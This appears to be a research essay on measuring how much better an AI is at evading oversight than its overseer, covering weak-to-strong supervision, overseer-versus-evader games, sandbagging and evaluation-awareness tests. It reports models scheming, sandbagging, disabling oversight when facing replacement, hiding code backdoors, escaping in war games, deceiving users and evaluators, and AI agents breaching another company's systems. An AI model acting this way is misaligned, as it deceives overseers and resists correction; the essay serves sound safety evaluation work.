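An AI system can do great damage while hiding nothing. An agent might wipe a customer database because it misread an instruction, or help a thief break into a bank because the thief asked. A model might even carry out a plan that it could never have devised. Balesni and colleagues note that someone could train a model to put security flaws into critical software even if the model could not scheme. Task competence also adds to the danger because more competent systems get more work and wider access. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks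 increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will eventually run powerful systems autonomously on a massive scale because doing so will be very productive.

All of this is true, and it rules out any claim that strategic capability matters most for AI risk in general. The objection has less force for scheming, because visible harm gives people a reason to respond. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, and that a lawsuit and a Senate hearing followed by the end of September. These responses did not undo the breach, but neither would have happened if nobody had discovered it.

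Scheming is covert by definition, but a model can still scheme badly and be caught, so the narrower claim is not trivial. Its substance is that failed schemes tend to do much less harm than successful ones, which depends on how overseers respond and could turn out to be false.

### Winning before anyone can respond

A system with enough technical skill might not need to hide for long. The formula for harm before discovery treated the harm as ending when the engineer noticed a change, but an overseer who needs an hour to respond can't stop an attack that takes ten minutes. Balesni and colleagues warn that a short sequence of actions might be enough for catastrophe, such as copying out the weights (the files that make up a trained model) of a system that can develop biological weapons. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly describes risks that escalate rapidly once a system has breached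 oversight.

More agents working faster would make this worse. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, says about a thousand agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. He expects companies that automate AI research to run groups hundreds of times larger, and the pace to keep increasing.

One reply is that a system must first reach a position from which a quick attack could work. Developers decide how much access to give a system based partly on their beliefs about its motives, so one that openly wanted to attack them would be unlikely to get the access it needed. Similarly, the AI in Bostrom's scenario acts openly only after a long period in which it had to seem friendly. Kokotajlo's forecast gives this reply some support, because he also expects people to depend on AI-written explanations to understand what is happening, and the more they do, the more a system could gain by misleading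 them.

Another reply, from Redwood Research's essay on rising capability, is that after escaping a company's control, an AI would still have to out-compete humans to take over. Even if the company were maximally reckless and escape were easy, this would take a very capable system.

The replies do not fully answer the objection. A system could cause a catastrophe well short of a takeover, and a developer might give it dangerous access without ever asking about its motives. Technical skill and access may matter more than skill at hiding when a few fast actions can do irreversible harm. The argument for strategic capability is strongest where harm builds up slowly or overseers have time to step in.

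### Propensity as the greater danger

Summerfield and colleagues raise another objection to the emphasis on capability. They dispute the view that a model's propensity to scheme is irrelevant because the capability alone creates a significant risk. They agree that the capability creates some risk, but one "of a different order" from the risk of a model that is inclined to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. On this view, overseers should worry less about a model that is very good at deception but always follows instructions than about a less skilled one that is inclined to work against them.

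Balesni and colleagues provide a way to compare the two factors. They write the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome as a product:

$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will})$$

If any factor is zero, the risk is zero. So Summerfield and colleagues are right that a capable model with no inclination to scheme poses no risk of this kind, though it could still be dangerous if someone told it to deceive. But the formula gives no reason to rank propensity above capability. Strategic capability helps determine the first factor, which covers a model's ability to reason about its situation and pursue a goal covertly. It also affects the third, because a schemer is more likely to cause serious harm if it can evade its overseers. Task competence contributes mainly to the third factor.

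The stronger reason to emphasise strategic capability is that it affects how well anyone can measure a model's chance of scheming. Suppose a capable model would succeed half the time if it schemed, and its developer can only say that its chance of scheming is between 0.1% and 10%. The overall risk is then between 0.05% and 5%, a hundredfold range. With the same uncertainty about scheming, a model that hides its scheming badly and would succeed only 1% of the time poses a risk of at most 0.1%. Good evidence that a model hides badly therefore lets its developer put a low upper limit on the estimated risk, whatever the model's motives are.

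Balesni and colleagues reach a similar position. They argue that evidence of good motives should only play a supporting role in safety cases because the science behind it is too immature. They also expect arguments from inability to become harder to make as models take on more complex tasks and become capable of sandbagging.

Summerfield and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how propensity and capability are related or how each changes as models grow, so researchers need to test them separately. *SchemeArena* tests separately whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they succeed when given guidance. It used older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

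### Abilities that rise together

General ability may raise all three factors in that product. Hobbhahn told Robert Wiblin that a sufficiently smart system with a misaligned goal should at least consider scheming. Redwood Research argues, in the essay on rising capability, that systems with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone detecting it. Skill at ordinary work may also carry over to scheming. *Scheming in the wild* raises the possibility that models which improve at long, helpful tasks will also improve at scheming, and *AI Deception* says that proficiency at long tasks creates the conditions for starting, sustaining and concealing risky activities. If task competence and strategic capability rise together, a single measure of general ability might serve just as well, and the distinction between them would soon stop being useful.

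The Redwood essay attaches rough numbers to the rise. It expresses risk as an equivalent chance of AI takeover and assumes that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment:

| What the AI systems can do | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Make AI research and development 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research and development 10 times as fast | about 5% |
| Fully automate AI research and development | 25% |

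The author calls these guesses very uncertain. They combine several mechanisms, including a greater chance of misalignment, wider use and access, and more skill at gaining power. Each mechanism needs a different response. For example, a developer can restrict a system's access without making it less skilled. A single score for general ability would not show which mechanism was causing the risk.

Strategic capability has not yet caught up with task competence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects which would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. The two abilities can be correlated and still need separate measurement, just as height and weight are correlated but enforcing a bridge's weight limit requires a scale. Even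 if the two abilities rose together across models, strategic capability would still depend on the overseer.

Any comfort that some developers take from the gap between task competence and strategic capability may not last. As long as good coding agents are poor at stealth, a company can use a very capable one and expect to notice most misconduct. As the gap narrows, high task competence becomes a reason to suspect high strategic capability, and a company that believes its agent lacks this capability needs direct evidence.

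### The claim that survives

The objections narrow the claim to the risk from scheming, which depends mainly on strategic capability, provided that overseers have time to intervene and act on what they find. Accidents, misuse and very fast attacks depend more on task competence, access and the people involved.

Within those limits, the claim also covers some models that aren't schemers in Carlsmith's strict sense, which requires a model to perform well in training in order to gain power later. He notes that a model with only short-term goals may also pretend to be harmless if it expects people to shut it down otherwise. The calculations about harm and evidence apply to that model too, because they depend on how well it hides, not why. A long run of good repairs is therefore a poor reason for the company with the payroll agent to shorten the engineer's reviews.

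## How the gap between overseer and model is measured

To decide how closely to check the payroll agent, the company wants to know how much more capable the agent is than its overseer. The answer depends on which ability the company measures. An agent could be much better than its overseer at writing code but no better at evading her checks than she is at catching it. The first experiments on this capability gap measured only skill at assigned tasks. Later experiments had models play against each other as overseer and evader. These games come closer to measuring strategic capability, although a player can still win through task competence.

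### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how people might supervise models much more capable than themselves, before such models existed. They used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate what it could do with perfect supervision.

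Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The gap is 20 percentage points, and training on the small model's labels recovered 12 of them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. The research group EleutherAI points out that a large model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would score 0.

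The denominator of PGR is the capability gap, but you can't tell from PGR how large that gap is. Scores of 78%, 79.2% and 80% also give a PGR of 0.6, although the supervisor is only two percentage points behind in that case.

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task:

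- On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that reinforced the large model's confidence in its own answers, even against the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.
- On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors.
- On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10%.

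The last task is a standard step in training chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

A model trained on flawed labels can outperform the supervisor that produced them. Burns and colleagues suggest that this happens because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should do. In their experiments, larger models copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

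The type of label error also mattered. A large model could learn to ignore random errors, but it tended to learn errors it could easily predict. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The extra confidence term, which had earlier raised PGR to about 0.8, raised it only to 0.046. This result is relevant to strategic capability because modelling the overseer is one of its components. A model that was very good at predicting its supervisor's answers might give those answers even if it had no aim of deceiving anyone.

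### Why a student is not an opponent

This experiment gave the large model no incentive to defeat its supervisor. The model learned from an unreliable supervisor, and it repeated any of the supervisor's mistakes because training rewarded agreement.

Burns and colleagues' plan for using the method on superhuman systems assumed that a model fresh from its initial training would be highly intelligent but would lack long-term goals, and so would not start out deceptive. They listed this among several assumptions that researchers needed to test. They also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be much better at imitating people than the study's large models were at imitating small ones. The large models had also probably seen similar questions and answers in their training data, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

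With a scheming model, PGR would be hard to interpret. A model that deliberately copied its supervisor's mistakes would score 0, the same as one that knew no better. Sandbagging could even raise the score. In the example above, suppose that the model trained on correct answers could have reached 80% but held back and scored 75%. PGR would rise from 0.6 to

$$\frac{72 - 60}{75 - 60} = 0.8$$

although the supervision had not improved. Training on correct answers might remove most such sandbagging, and none of these experiments found any. Still, the measure depends on the large model showing what it can do.

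Later research changed many parts of the setup, but most of it still assumed that the student cooperates. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same three training runs. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) drops the assumption of clean data and studies supervisors whose labels have systematic biases, such as biases tied to demographic groups.

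Other work tries to explain how a student model can outperform its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show mathematically that the student's expected gain over its teacher depends on how much the two models' predictions differ. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers whether the student needs any built-in advantage, by analysing a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model, where the student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. If a student can improve on its teacher under those conditions, the improvement alone is not evidence of a capability gap.

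A high PGR can also overstate progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with small open models as supervisor and student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat preference task. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and their best method also worked on mathematics and code. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts that made no use of the supervision, such as choosing the most common answer to a maths problem because it is often correct.

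### Separate ratings for overseeing and evading

Engels and colleagues made the stronger model the overseer's opponent. Each model has one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an evader, and the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its overseer rating and its opponent's evader rating. Every 400 points in the evader's favour multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

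Engels and colleagues had each overseer play each evader, recorded how often each side won, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

They measured general ability separately, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. This let them examine how much an advantage in general ability is worth in a particular game. They expected the relationship to have a flat part, a rising part and another flat part:

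$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is general ability, $E$ is the rating in the game, and the slope $\alpha$ is the number of game points gained per point of general ability. Below $g_1$, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, like a toddler playing chess. Extra ability also stops helping above $g_2$, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

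Engels and colleagues ran a simple check by having language models write programs to play a counting game. Players take turns to raise a running count by between one and four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop somewhere from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 11, 6 or 1 can also always win. The ratings broadly followed the expected curve, staying flat among the weaker models, then rising, and levelling off once models had found the perfect strategy.

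### What a 400-point gap is worth

Suppose a model is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, that both are on the rising part of the curve, and that the game favours neither side when general ability is equal. With a slope of 0.5, the model's lead in the game is 200 points, so the overseer wins

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{200/400}} \approx 24\%$$

of the time. With a slope of 1 the lead is the full 400 points, and the overseer wins only about 9% of the time. With a slope of 0 general ability makes no difference, and each side wins half the time.

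The upper plateau can protect an overseer. If she is 100 points below it and the model is 300 points above it, only 100 points of the model's 400-point advantage count. At a slope of 1, she would win about 36% of the time, instead of the 9% she would win if all 400 points counted.

The overseer and the evader can have different slopes, in which case safety can change even when the gap in general ability stays constant. Suppose each point of general ability adds 1 game point for the evader but only 0.25 for the overseer, and the evader currently leads by 200 game points. If the company upgrades both models by 200 general points, the general gap stays the same, but the evader gains 200 game points and the overseer gains only 50. The evader's lead grows to 350 game points, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 24% to about 12%.

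### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then fitted these curves to four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one player who is secretly working against them. The players discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out each day, and the secret player removes a villager each night. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models defending different answers and has to pick the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another checks the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the monitor trying to stop it.

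| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Evader's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the evader's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance of success for a chain of overseers, explained below.

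In three of the four games, general ability helped overseers more than evaders. But an overseer who improves faster can remain behind for a long time if she starts far enough back. Although the slopes in Wargames favour the overseer, her success rate there is the lowest of the four games because the AI system escaped often whichever model played it.

Since the two debaters argue against each other, extra skill presumably helps the one defending the truth as well as the one defending a falsehood. This is a good property in a method of oversight, but it means the debaters' flat rating does not measure how well a single model could mislead a judge with nobody to contradict it. Engels and colleagues also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The pattern did not hold on one of the four question sets they tried, where the judge's rating hardly rose either.

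Another approach is to measure the oversight method instead of the overseer and the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other methods. It proposes the agent score difference, which measures how strongly a method favours telling the truth. This helps in choosing between methods, but it does not measure how far a given model is ahead of its overseer.

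### When a better evader is only a better programmer

Backdoor Code is the most useful of the four games for separating strategic capability from task competence, because winning takes some of each. The evader had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a different answer on an input of the evader's choosing. The altered program then had to get past the overseer. The chance of winning is therefore a product:

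$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{works}) \times P(\text{gets past the overseer} \mid \text{works})$$

The first factor is mostly programming skill. Only the second concerns the overseer.

Models with more general ability won more often as evaders. But when Engels and colleagues looked only at alterations that worked, the stronger models were no more likely to get theirs past the overseer. They won more often because they produced working alterations more often.

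A made-up example shows how much task competence can affect a rating. Suppose a weak model produces a working alteration 40% of the time, a stronger one does so 80% of the time, and 30% of working alterations get past the overseer in both cases. The weak model wins 12% of its games and the stronger one 24%. Against the same overseer, the stronger model rates about 146 Elo points higher, although the two models are equally good at hiding a fault.

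Extending that trend would also be a mistake. A still stronger model whose alterations always worked would win 30% of its games, which would add only about 53 more points to its rating. After that, its rating could rise only if it became better at getting working alterations past the overseer. A steep slope measured while models are learning to do the task may be a poor guide to what happens once they can all do it.

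This result does not show that skill at hiding things stays the same as models improve, because a better deceiver may have had little opportunity to show its skill. The programs came with thorough tests, which encouraged small, simple changes, and Engels and colleagues say most of these would have been obvious to a human reader. Real software is spread over many files, which offers more places to hide a fault and gives the reviewer more to read.

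The game also left out much of what makes oversight hard to evade. A model had up to five attempts to produce a working alteration before the overseer saw anything, with no penalty for failure. It did not have to answer questions about its work or judge whether an attempt was worth the risk. The result gives the engineer reviewing the payroll program a reason not to treat a model's win rate in such a game as a measure of how well it could deceive her.

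### Dividing a large gap into smaller ones

One proposal for supervising very capable systems is to divide the gap between overseer and model into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

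For a slope of 1, a total general gap $\Delta$ divided into $n$ equal steps, and a game in which the overseer has a head start of $A$ points against an equally able evader, the chance is

$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n \,-\, A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

With a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
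| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier but add chances to fail. In an even game, the added risk outweighs the benefit, so one step is best. With a large head start, two steps are better than one, but four are too many.

The success rates of 13.5%, 51.7%, 10.0% and 9.4% for the four games come from the same kind of calculation, using each game's fitted slopes and the best number of equal steps. They fall further as the gap grows. The 51.7% for Debate is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by tossing a coin between two answers, so at this gap the model predicts almost no benefit from having a judge who reads the arguments.

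The other games have different baselines, so the four rates are hard to compare. In Mafia, if every daily vote removed a player at random, the villagers would win about 38% or 47% of the time, depending on whether the game began with a day or a night. The estimate of 13.5% is far below either figure. Perhaps a much more able opponent could turn the villagers against each other so well that they would do better by voting at random. But the Elo formula also has no minimum, so the overseer's estimated chance of winning falls towards zero as the gap widens, even in a game where guessing would guarantee a higher chance.

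The estimates also extrapolate from limited data. The models tested had leaderboard scores of roughly 1100 to 1400, so a gap of 400 points is about as wide as the whole range or wider. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a model that got past its overseer at one step could mislead everyone at the next.

### Problems with both sides of the measurement

Engels and colleagues told the evaders in these games to deceive instead of training them to do so, partly because they could not retrain many of the models. They accept that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Telling models to deceive also lets their willingness to play affect the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames, so the researchers left it out of that game. A model that played without full effort would have received a low rating for reasons unrelated to its skill.

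Another problem with Wargames is that describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated every game and decided whether the AI system had escaped, so a plan only had to work in Gemini's story. In about 12% of the games, Gemini introduced the same character, a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, usually as the person the AI system was trying to manipulate. Engels and colleagues also found that all the models used much the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not escape more often.

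Chatbot Arena scores are also a weak measure of general ability because they reflect which replies people like. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the irregular results in the counting game. If a company trained its chatbot to be more agreeable and its score rose by 50 points, the capability gap would appear to grow even if the chatbot were no better at anything that matters for oversight. The leaderboard also doesn't rate people, so it can't place the payroll engineer on the same scale as the agent she reviews.

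Engels and colleagues published these results in the spring of 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. The fitted slopes may not apply to the new models, some of which could be on a plateau that the older ones never reached. Backdoor Code might now be more informative, because current coding agents would probably produce a working alteration almost every time, so differences between their win rates would depend mainly on how well they got it past the overseer.

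## How strategic capability is tested separately from task skill

Suppose the company with the payroll program wants to know how well its agent could get an unwanted change past the engineer. It runs a trial in which the agent has to repair the overtime rule and also slip in one harmless extra line that the engineer would reject if she noticed it. The agent fails. The failure alone doesn't show that the agent has little strategic capability, because five different explanations fit the result.

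| Why the agent failed | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| It lacks the task skill | It can't add the line even when someone openly assigns the job |
| It lacks strategic skill | It can add the line openly and tries to do so covertly, but the engineer notices |
| It refuses | It declines, or submits only the honest repair |
| It is sandbagging | Its score jumps after a little training on correct answers |
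| It recognises the test | It behaves differently when it has less reason to suspect a test |

Of the five explanations, only a lack of strategic skill would support the company's conclusion, and the company can be confident in that explanation only after ruling out the other four. The explanations can also overlap. For example, an agent that recognises a test may respond by refusing or sandbagging.

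### Measuring the task alone

The simplest control is to assign the same change openly first. If the agent adds the line in 95 of 100 open trials but gets it past the engineer in only 20 of 100 covert ones, weak programming explains very few of the covert failures. Without the open trials, the company couldn't rule out that the agent writes working code only a fifth of the time and the engineer never notices.

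Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an honesty test with a similar control. The researchers first asked each model factual questions in a neutral setting to find out what it believed. They then put it in situations that gave it a reason to say something else. In the results below, accuracy is the share of beliefs that were correct, and honesty is the share of statements under pressure that matched the model's earlier belief.

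| Model | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 85% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 49% |

The three models had about the same amount of knowledge, so knowledge can't explain the large differences in their honesty. But the test measures willingness to lie more than skill at lying, because the lies didn't have to convince anyone.

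Researchers can also keep the task the same and change only the oversight. A later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models harmful requests in two stages, one presented as monitored evaluation and the other as unmonitored deployment. A model that could not comply would fail in both stages, so a gap between them suggests that the model changed its behaviour. Most models remained under control by this measure, but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception.

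A stricter version of this control, used in the sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* (2026), keeps only the questions that the same model answered correctly under ordinary conditions. Evaluators who do this need to allow for luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It gets about 80 right, but if it tries those 80 again, it will get only about 64 right, even though it isn't holding back. A second run on the selected questions under ordinary conditions would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

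Human results help show how hard the strategic part is. The agent's 20% success rate at getting the extra line past the engineer would look weak if experienced programmers managed 80%, but alarming if they managed 5%. Slater and colleagues included human participants in their tests of producing false beliefs for much the same reason. The people need the same time and tools as the model, or the comparison will partly measure those differences.

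### Refusals and the choice of denominator

Suppose the agent refuses in 60 of 100 covert trials and gets the line past the engineer in 16 of the other 40. Its success rate is then either

$$\frac{16}{100} = 16\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{16}{40} = 40\%$$

The 16% is how often asking this agent to deceive the engineer leads to a change that gets through. That would interest a company worried about a dishonest employee giving the agent such an instruction. The 40% is how often the agent succeeds when it tries. This is closer to strategic capability, and it's more relevant to a scheming agent, which would have no reason to refuse its own plan.

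Even the 40% may be misleading, because the agent might have refused the harder cases or the easier ones. If it had tried all 100, it could have succeeded in 16 to 76. The company can also learn from the 24 failed attempts. If the extra line broke the program in 10 of them, the engineer saw 30 working changes and missed the extra line in 16, or about 53%.

Reporting refusals beside both rates also guards against false trends. If the next version of the agent refuses only 10 times and succeeds in the same 40% of its attempts, its overall success rate rises from 16% to 36%, so it would look more than twice as dangerous even though it is no better at deception.

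Evaluators can reduce refusals by testing a version of the model with weaker safeguards. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recommends that developers give outside evaluators access to such versions.

### Sandbagging

Evaluators can usually see a refusal, but a sandbagging model appears to try and fail. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a check for below-chance scores that forensic neuropsychologists use to identify people who fake an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knew nothing would average 25 correct answers and would score 10 or fewer less than 0.02% of the time. A score of 10 would therefore be strong evidence that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them. The check can't detect sandbagging that leaves the score at or above chance. It also worked poorly on small models, which, when told to underperform,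 favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a mathematical model of repeated testing to build a statistical test meant to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using a series of scores rather than a single score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detection works against an opponent by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the hidden ability was there. The other team had to find the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours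 with permission to train them, it classified two correctly.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The lack of proof may matter less for measuring capability, because a company that wants to know what its agent can do needs the higher score, whether or not the lower one was deliberate.

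It's less clear that this remedy would work for strategic capability. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations from other tasks did not remove the sandbagging, so evaluators would need examples from the task they were testing. In the payroll trial, a correct demonstration would show how to deceive the engineer successfully, and training on it might teach the agent a skill it lacked. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

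Skill at sandbagging can be measured. Shanghai AI Lab recorded each model's normal score on 200 multiple-choice questions, then told the model to aim for specific scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ-32b both normally scored about 90%. When the target was below their normal score, Gemini missed it by an average of 13 percentage points and QwQ by 56. QwQ may have been unable to control its score, or it may have ignored the instruction, so a sandbagging test can be as ambiguous as a deception test.

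### Recognising the test

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers have to change that suspicion and keep everything else the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its written reasoning. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The unedited test therefore understated how often o3 acts covertly when it isn't reasoning about being tested.

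Other models seem to react less than o3 to being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A correction based on o3 could therefore be wrong for another model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studied six open models, concludes that no single metric can capture evaluation awareness.

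Comparing agents that suspect a test with agents that don't can also mislead. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that represent different people, an automated judge found suspicion of a test in 90 of 350 cases, 71 of them from two DeepSeek models. Suspicious and unsuspicious agents differed slightly in how often they deceived, mostly because the two groups contained different mixes of models. It's safer to compare suspicious and unsuspicious cases from the same model.

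A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies such cases using a marker in a model's output that labels each instance.

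A model that recognises a capability test could score lower or higher than it otherwise would. It might hold back if it expects a high score to bring restrictions, but a model asked to deceive someone might comply more readily if it thinks the exercise is harmless. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn warns that safety tests now provide much less information than before, and that attempts to reduce evaluation awareness may only make it harder to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Human red teams can help limit this uncertainty because their effort doesn't depend on what a model suspects.

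### Apollo Research's in-context scheming tests

Some of the best-known scheming tests measure capability and propensity together. In Apollo Research's tests of in-context scheming, a model receives a goal and then discovers an obstacle to it, such as a plan by its developers to replace it. The evaluators record whether the model responds covertly, for example by disabling oversight. In the version with the strongest prompting, they tell the model that nothing except its goal matters.

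The evaluators originally hoped that this push would override the model's own inclinations, so that the score would measure only its ability to see that scheming would help. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* concedes that the push doesn't do this reliably. A model may see that scheming would help and still not do it, so the evaluators are not confident that a model scoring 0.7 is more capable than one scoring 0.3. Suppose one model recognises the opportunity in 70% of trials and always takes it, while another recognises it every time but takes it in only 30%. The second model scores lower even though it is better at recognising the opportunity.

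A score above zero shows that a model is capable of basic scheming reasoning, but not that the scheme would have worked. In one trial, an early version of Claude Opus 4 produced an unusually elaborate plan, but it contained a configuration error and would probably have failed even in the simplified test environment.

Without the strong push, the released model schemed about half as often as the early version, but with it, the two did not differ significantly. This suggests that later training changed the model's inclination to scheme more than its ability, although the push does not isolate ability well enough to be sure.

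Apollo Research also expects evaluation awareness to make these tests less useful. Newer models checked file sizes and dates and noticed implausible ones, which forced the evaluators to change the scenarios. Models realised in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and took that into account, in fewer than 1% of cases. But the evaluators call their check for this superficial, and they could not see the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

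The evaluators still run the tests, partly because reading the transcripts helps them design more targeted ones, but they are moving away from trying to separate capability from propensity in scheming. That is reasonable for an evaluator looking for warning signs, but a developer that wants to argue that its model could not get past an overseer still needs to measure capability alone.

*SchemeArena* tries to separate strategic capability from task skill by using 400 scenarios in which an agent can complete the assigned task without scheming. Without a long-term goal or any hints, agents schemed in 22% to 32% of trials. With a goal and detailed hints about how to pursue it, o1 schemed in 98%, up from 71% with light hints. A high rate with detailed hints shows that an agent can carry out someone else's strategy, but strategic capability also includes devising one. Propensity to scheme also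 affects these capability tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 76% of trials with a goal alone but only 63% with a light hint, which is very unlikely to have made it less able to scheme.

These rates also depend on the AI judge that labels the transcripts. On a sample that people also labelled, the judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of its scheming labels that were correct) and 100% recall (the share of scheming transcripts it caught). All three figures can be true only if the judge labelled every transcript in the sample as scheming, so the sample provides no evidence that it can recognise a transcript without scheming. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a behavioural number alone, because automated measures make errors that people find only by reading the transcripts.

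### Deception with and without instructions

Pham tested the same four models with and without instructions to deceive. In the restaurant game, a consultant named Maya earns her commission if a tourist named Alex chooses Coco over the restaurant he would prefer. One set of instructions asks Maya to balance her business needs against her reputation. The other tells her to steer Alex to Coco and to lie if necessary.

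When told to deceive, models succeeded almost every time, with GPT-4o the main exception. Without such instructions, whether they chose to deceive depended heavily on the model and the setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deceived Alex in 85% of trials when he fully trusted Maya and both could see their past consultations. When Alex trusted her less, the other three models chose to deceive in at most half of trials, but 95% to 100% of those attempts succeeded.

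Like the payroll agent's 40%, those high success rates include only the runs in which the model made an attempt, and the samples are small. Pham lists 15 runs for the setting with less trust, so attempts in half of them would total about seven. A model with a true success rate of 65% would still succeed in all seven about 5% of the time.

In the other game, Peer Evaluation, a misaligned AI system faces an AI evaluator that decides whether to approve it. If the system confesses, it earns 5 points for approval and none for rejection. If it hides its misalignment, it earns 15 points for approval and loses 10 for rejection. All four models chose to deceive every time, with or without instructions, and all except Llama 3.3 always won approval.

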